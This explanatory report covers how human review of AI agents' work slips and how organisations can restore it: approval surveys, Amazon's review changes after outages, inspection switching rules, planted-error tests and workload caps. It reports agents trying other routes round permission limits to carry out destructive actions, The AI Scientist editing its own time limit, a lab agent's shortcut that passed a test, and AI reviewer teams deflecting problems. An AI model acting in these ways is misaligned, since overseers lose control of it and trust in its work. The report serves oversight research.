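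JumpCloud warns that the two surveys used different questions and different mixes of respondents. Its earlier announcement also casts doubt on the increase from 11% to 26%, because it said that 24% of organizations, not 11%, let agents take high-risk actions with no human supervision. The 24% and 11% figures may come from different questions, but 26% is barely higher than 24%.

JumpCloud's *New Study* (2026), a press release, claims in its headline that most organizations have abandoned human oversight of AI. That is true only if the count includes the 44% that use automated review after the AI acts. JumpCloud sells software for controlling what AI agents can access, so it benefits if customers worry about oversight.

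The earlier survey also found that organizations required human approval in 48% of test deployments and 29% of important business ones. Errors usually do more harm in real business, but an organization may reasonably require approval for every action during a trial and relax that rule once the agent has a good record. Whether relaxing it is justified depends on how many actions the organization checked and how closely the trial resembled the real work, and the survey covers neither.

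New Relic, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, commissioned a survey of 200 US technology leaders, reported in *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026). In it, 62% said their teams often or always trusted AI-generated code enough to release it without checking it line by line. The survey is a single measurement, so it does not show that review has declined. A team that has thorough tests and reads the risky parts may also have good reasons not to read every line.

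Of the same leaders, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code, but 78% reported more incidents in the past year and 41% said at least half of their AI-generated code needed significant rework. New Relic thinks AI code looks good to reviewers and then fails in use. The incidents could also come from a larger volume of code, as in Faros' later figures. But if leaders judge quality by how code looks in review, their trust may grow even if the code works no better.

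### How well does each explanation fit?

Lack of time is the explanation with the best evidence. In the patent study, examiners granted more applications after the office cut their hours. The growing delays in software review fit the same pattern. Experiments support habituation, particularly the one in which testers missed dangerous commands more often later in a session, but that experiment lasted hours, not months. Justified trust is plausible because coding agents have improved so much, and Anthropic's record of its own staff shows that people intervened less while the agent succeeded more.

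None of the workplace records can show how much each explanation contributes. To find out, a team would have to audit drafts before review and finished work after it, and repeat both audits as volume grew. If the error rate fell in drafts and stayed level in finished work, the team would have good reason to read less. If the draft error rate stayed the same and more errors got through review, the team could give some reviewers less work for a few weeks. Those reviewers would catch more errors if lack of time was the problem, and would probably change little if the problem was habit.

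The software findings may not apply to hospitals. The number of notes a doctor reviews depends on the number of patients, and clinicians with AI scribes saw only about half an additional patient a week, so Naito expects that a fixed medical staff could keep up. But a doctor who reads 20 good notes a day could become less attentive through habituation even if that number never changes.

None of the hospital studies described earlier, including the two-month UC Davis pilot, follows the same clinicians for long enough to test this.

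A more accurate scribe could make doctors' review worse. In the Davis drafts, 5.3% of notes had a potentially serious error. At that rate, a doctor with 20 notes a day would have about one such error to find each day, and finding it would remind the doctor to keep reading. At 0.5%, there would be about one every ten working days. Although far fewer patients would be at risk, the doctor would get much less practice at catching the remaining errors.

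## What restores review or keeps it from slipping?

Organizations often tighten review after something breaks and later have to decide whether to keep the stricter rules. Amazon reportedly tightened its rules in March 2026 after a series of failures in its online store.

### Amazon after the March outages

Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in one week. During one of them, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report about a document staff prepared for a meeting on the outages. The document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that reference was deleted before the meeting.

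Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's infrastructure, told staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. He also reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). NDTV, citing Business Insider, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that required engineers to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it.

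Amazon disputed much of this in a post that *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to 11 March. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, and told Fortune that junior engineers did not need a senior colleague's sign-off.

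These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon could require two reviewers for every change to 335 systems and still truthfully deny having a rule for AI users, because the requirement would apply whether or not an engineer used AI. The disagreement about the cause is partly about definitions. Amazon calls the incident a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far, but the engineer was also acting on AI-drafted advice that contained an error. A rule that covered only AI-written code would not have caught that error.

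A second reviewer helps most when both read carefully. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch 75%. If each catches only 30% because they are relying on the other, together they catch 51%, barely more than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

If the 90-day reset began around the time of the meeting, it ended in early June. Public accounts do not show whether Amazon kept the double review after that or whether outages became rarer.

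Amazon was also planning to produce much more code. *From AI-Assisted to AI-Native* (Liguori, 2026) describes a pilot in which 50 teams in Amazon's retail division used AI coding tools. Half of the teams less than tripled their rate of releasing changes, while the other half had a median increase of 4.5 times. Liguori attributes the difference to the faster teams reorganizing their work around AI agents, while the others added AI assistants to their existing routines. Amazon wanted to extend the faster teams' approach to 2,000 more teams. A team that releases 4.5 times as many changes, with two reviews for each instead of one, needs nine times as many reviews. Liguori notes that engineers early in their careers can find reviewing AI-written code harder than writing it themselves, so Amazon could not easily staff those reviews with its newest engineers.

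*An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) reproduces an October memo in which Amazon's engineering leaders told staff that long-term outcomes were the best measure of their work. They called counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, although they added that such measures correlate well with results for now. The same criticism applies to a two-reviewer rule, because a company can count signatures without learning whether anyone read the code.

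### The case against more approvals

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, predicted that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly will start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency.

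Brandwine prefers fixed limits on what agents can do. Amazon prohibits destructive actions, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Each agent also has its own identity, so the log shows when an agent acted on a person's behalf. Whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for any outage it causes, even if they didn't approve each step.

The evidence for Brandwine's criticism is fairly good. In Anthropic's experiment, only about 5% of testers refused a dangerous command after 50 or more earlier requests. There is less evidence for the alternative, a fixed limit. Fatigue doesn't affect such a limit, but Brandwine acknowledges that an agent can persist with a destructive plan, such as deleting a database in order to upgrade it, and try another route when it lacks permission. He says that explaining to the agent why the action would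 do damage gave much better results, but he gives no figures.

A limit also has to be one that the agent cannot change. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

Permissions can stop an agent from deleting customer records, but an agent that is allowed to send letters can still send one with the wrong deadline. Limits on the agent also would not have prevented the March incident, in which an engineer acted on the AI's advice. Limiting how much of the store one engineer's mistake could affect might have contained it.

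Brandwine's argument is strongest for frequent, mostly harmless requests. It applies better to an engineer who approves 50 commands an hour than to one who reviews three critical changes a week. A company could therefore use fixed limits for routine actions and still require careful human review of changes to its most important systems.

### What does the responsible person need?

A person named as the owner of an AI agent may still be unable to prevent its failures. Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, warn that such a person may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely. They argue that effective oversight requires the person to understand what the agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control it, and be able to step in before the damage spreads. Companies often provide a pause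 button, but it is of little use if the person cannot tell when to press it.

Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how hard it can be to see what an agent has done. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the test allowed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

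The same shortcut would have given a wrong result with a less typical fly. An organization that checks only finished answers would consider this agent reliable until it produced such a result.

Examining the agent's steps can take a long time, however. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour at an ordinary pace.

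Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are less noticeable. This fits the experiments in which people missed more errors when errors were rare. The laboratory fieldwork did not measure this effect.

Passi and Singh recommend giving overseers time, training and the authority to halt an agent, revoke its credentials or order it to repeat the work. Before anything goes wrong, organizations that buy agents should also secure access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent assessment. Passi and Singh do not test whether these measures lead people to catch more errors, but the recommendations can help identify someone who is an agent's owner in name only. For example, an owner who has half an hour a day to oversee an agent that sends 200 letters a day has nine seconds per letter.

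### Rules for tightening and relaxing inspection

An organization also needs to decide when to check more and when it can safely check less. Manufacturers use switching rules for this. The best-known rules come from MIL-STD-105, a former US military standard for acceptance sampling, and its international successor, ISO 2859-1. In both standards, the results from recent batches determine which of three levels of inspection applies.

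| Change | When inspectors make it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | They have rejected two out of five or fewer consecutive batches |
| Tightened to normal | They have accepted five batches in a row |
| Normal to reduced | They have accepted a longer run of batches, production is steady, and someone in authority agrees |
| Reduced to normal | They reject one batch, or production becomes irregular |

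The military standard required at least 10 accepted batches, with few faults among them, before inspection could be reduced. ISO 2859-1 uses a points score that takes 10 to 15 good batches to build up, depending on the sampling plan. If inspectors keep rejecting batches under tightened inspection, they stop accepting the product until the supplier fixes the problem.

Applying these rules to AI drafts is a proposal, but its effects are easy to calculate. Suppose an organization produces 400 AI-drafted letters a week and treats each week's letters as a batch. The sample sizes below are illustrative, and the last two columns assume that inspectors find every error in the letters they check.

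| Level | Letters checked | Faulty letters allowed | Chance of passing at a 0.5% error rate | Chance of passing at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 20 | 0 | 90% | 36% |
| Normal | 50 | 1 | 97% | 28% |
| Tightened | 80 | 1 | 94% | 9% |

Now suppose the error rate starts at 0.5%. Before week 13 the vendor updates the model, and the rate rises to 5%. The organization fixes the problem after week 16. Under the military standard's ten-batch rule, 20 weeks might go like this:

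| Weeks | Level | Letters checked per week | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Normal | 50 | All accepted |
| 11 and 12 | Reduced | 20 | Both accepted |
| 13 | Reduced | 20 | Rejected |
| 14 | Normal | 50 | Rejected |
| 15 | Normal | 50 | Accepted |
| 16 | Normal | 50 | Rejected |
| 17 to 20 | Tightened | 80 | All accepted |

Staff needed ten good weeks to earn lighter inspection and lost it after one bad week. Inspection will stay tightened until they have accepted five batches in a row, so normal inspection can resume in week 22 at the earliest.

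The samples total 1,030 letters, almost the same number as if staff had checked 50 every week. The rules saved little work here but moved some of it from the quiet weeks to the period after the trouble. If staff also check every remaining letter in the three rejected batches, they read another 1,080.

The rules did not catch everything. Week 15 passed by luck, and on average 17 or 18 faulty letters would have gone out in a week like that. Staff should also have returned to normal inspection in week 13, without waiting for a rejection, because a model update means production is no longer steady.

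Deming's objection to sampling matters less here because the organization also uses the samples to check whether the error rate changes from week to week. Like an error budget, the rules commit people in advance to slowing down, but they can take effect before customers see the errors.

Switching rules protect against informal decisions to check less. Their main weakness is that a careless inspector can cause inspection to relax by missing errors. If 2% of letters contain an error and inspectors find every error in their samples, the tool has about a 5% chance of passing ten normal inspections in a row. If inspectors find only half of the errors, that chance rises to 39%.

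### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organization can test its reviewers by putting known errors into the work and counting how many they find. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

Suppose a manager plants 40 errors and reviewers find 20. Their detection rate is about 50%, although with only 40 errors it could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The manager can also use the result to estimate how many real errors there were:

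real errors present ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

If reviewers caught half of the planted errors and found 15 real ones in the same work, there were probably about 30 real errors, and about 15 escaped. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. A manager who plants only misspelled names will overestimate the detection rate and underestimate how many harder-to-find errors, such as missing allergies, escaped.

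Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. For a doctor who signs 20 notes a day, one planted error a day would make errors about as frequent as they were in the Davis pilot, even if the scribe seldom made a serious one.

The best evidence that planting known errors helps reviewers catch real ones comes from an image-labeling experiment by Epping and colleagues. Adding more cancerous cells with known answers led people to miss fewer cancerous cells in their real work but raise more false alarms. Planting errors would therefore probably make reviewers interrupt more correct work too. It is not yet clear whether regular planting would keep reviewers of AI drafts alert for months.

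Planting errors in live medical notes could also injure patients, for example if a doctor overlooked a planted overdose and the software failed to remove it. A hospital could use realistic practice notes instead, but doctors who recognized them might read them more carefully than real ones.

### Random audits and fresh reviewers

Random audits of finished work avoid that danger because they look for errors already there. They can also reveal a falling detection rate, though small audits reveal only a large drop.

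Whether audits make reviewers more careful is less certain. If one reviewed draft in 20 goes to an auditor, a reviewer who handles 20 drafts a day can expect about one audit a day. That might encourage careful reading, but only if the reviewer hears about the results. US cervical screening laboratories use a supervisor's recheck of negative slides to help determine how many slides each screener may examine. This rule is established practice, but it isn't evidence of how much the recheck improves detection.

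Rotating reviewers is a more speculative safeguard. *Habituation at the Gate* found that people approved more AI-written code as they gained experience reviewing it, which suggests rotation might help, but the study did not test it. A new reviewer may also lack the knowledge to notice that a change will break something elsewhere.

Anthropic's experiment suggests an upper limit on how much short sessions could help. About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, so even if every approval came from someone just starting a session, about 83% of such commands would still get through. Rotation might help people who start out careful.

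### Making errors easier to see

Tired reviewers may check more if checking takes less effort. Citations and stated confidence roughly halved the amount of output that needed human review in Ahuja's tests. However, a clearer display of an agent's work did not make people more accurate.

Passi and Singh propose letting users click on any part of an output to see the steps that produced it. They also describe a simpler aid from the biology lab. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a researcher can tell from a glance at two lines on a plot whether the agent is tracking the correct movement.

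Even a good visual check can miss an error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and a plot of the labels would still look plausible. A team that uses quick checks like this should occasionally do a full one to learn what the quick checks miss.

Some Amazon teams now do part of the checking before human review. Liguori describes agents that test their own code on the engineer's computer, fix whatever fails and return the work only when it meets a stated standard. The tests are fast because they use stand-ins for other services, but they can miss problems with the real ones. For complicated work, engineers also agree on a written specification with the AI first, because a misunderstanding is much easier to correct in one document than in code spread across many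 files.

These habits could plausibly save reviewers' time, but the pilot measured how quickly teams released changes, not how many errors got through. Teams also adopted several habits together, so the results do not show which ones mattered.

### AI reviewers can leave the checking to one another

AI reviewers can neglect a problem they expect another agent to handle, even though they don't get tired. Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), examined why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the safety gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

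Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. Teams did better when one agent was the named safety lead, or when a coordinating agent published a safety specification for the others. This experiment directly supports naming someone responsible, but the agents had no workload or career pressures, so it does not show that a named human owner would catch more errors.

The finding matters for workflows like OpenAI's, in which Codex asks other agents to review a change, then revises it until they have no objections. If five agents raise no objection, each may have left the difficult part to the others. A team could instead give each reviewer a separate job, such as comparing doses with the source or listing facts that the draft omits. This is a proposal, but a similar fact-by-fact check helped AI find omissions in tests by Fox and colleagues.

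AI reviewers are also easier than people to test with planted errors. A team can run them on copies of old work, where no planted error can reach a customer, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. The instructions need checking too. In Lijo's experiment, a false statement that errors were rare led the reviewer to miss nine of 12 errors.

### Limiting how much work arrives

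None of these safeguards creates enough time for review if the workload keeps growing. On 1 October 2026 the preprint site arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, calling the cap a stopgap in response to AI. arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

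Submissions rose anyway, to a then-record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have had an effect, since there might have been even more papers without it, and one month is a short trial. But a limit per person does not limit the total. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach October's figure, and co-authors could take turns as the submitter.

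A company can control its volume more directly than a public archive can, because it can stop its AI from starting new drafts when the review queue is full. If reviewers have 40 hours a week in total and each draft takes 15 minutes to check, they can handle 160 drafts a week. Further drafts would wait until the company hired another reviewer, found a quicker way to check, or openly decided to check less.

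A limit like this protects the time for each review, but it doesn't prevent habituation. It would also slow the work, so managers under pressure may raise the limit or shorten the 15 minutes. US cervical screening laboratories have less freedom to do that because a federal rule sets their limit. A laboratory that receives more slides than its screeners are allowed to examine has to find more screeners or let the slides wait.
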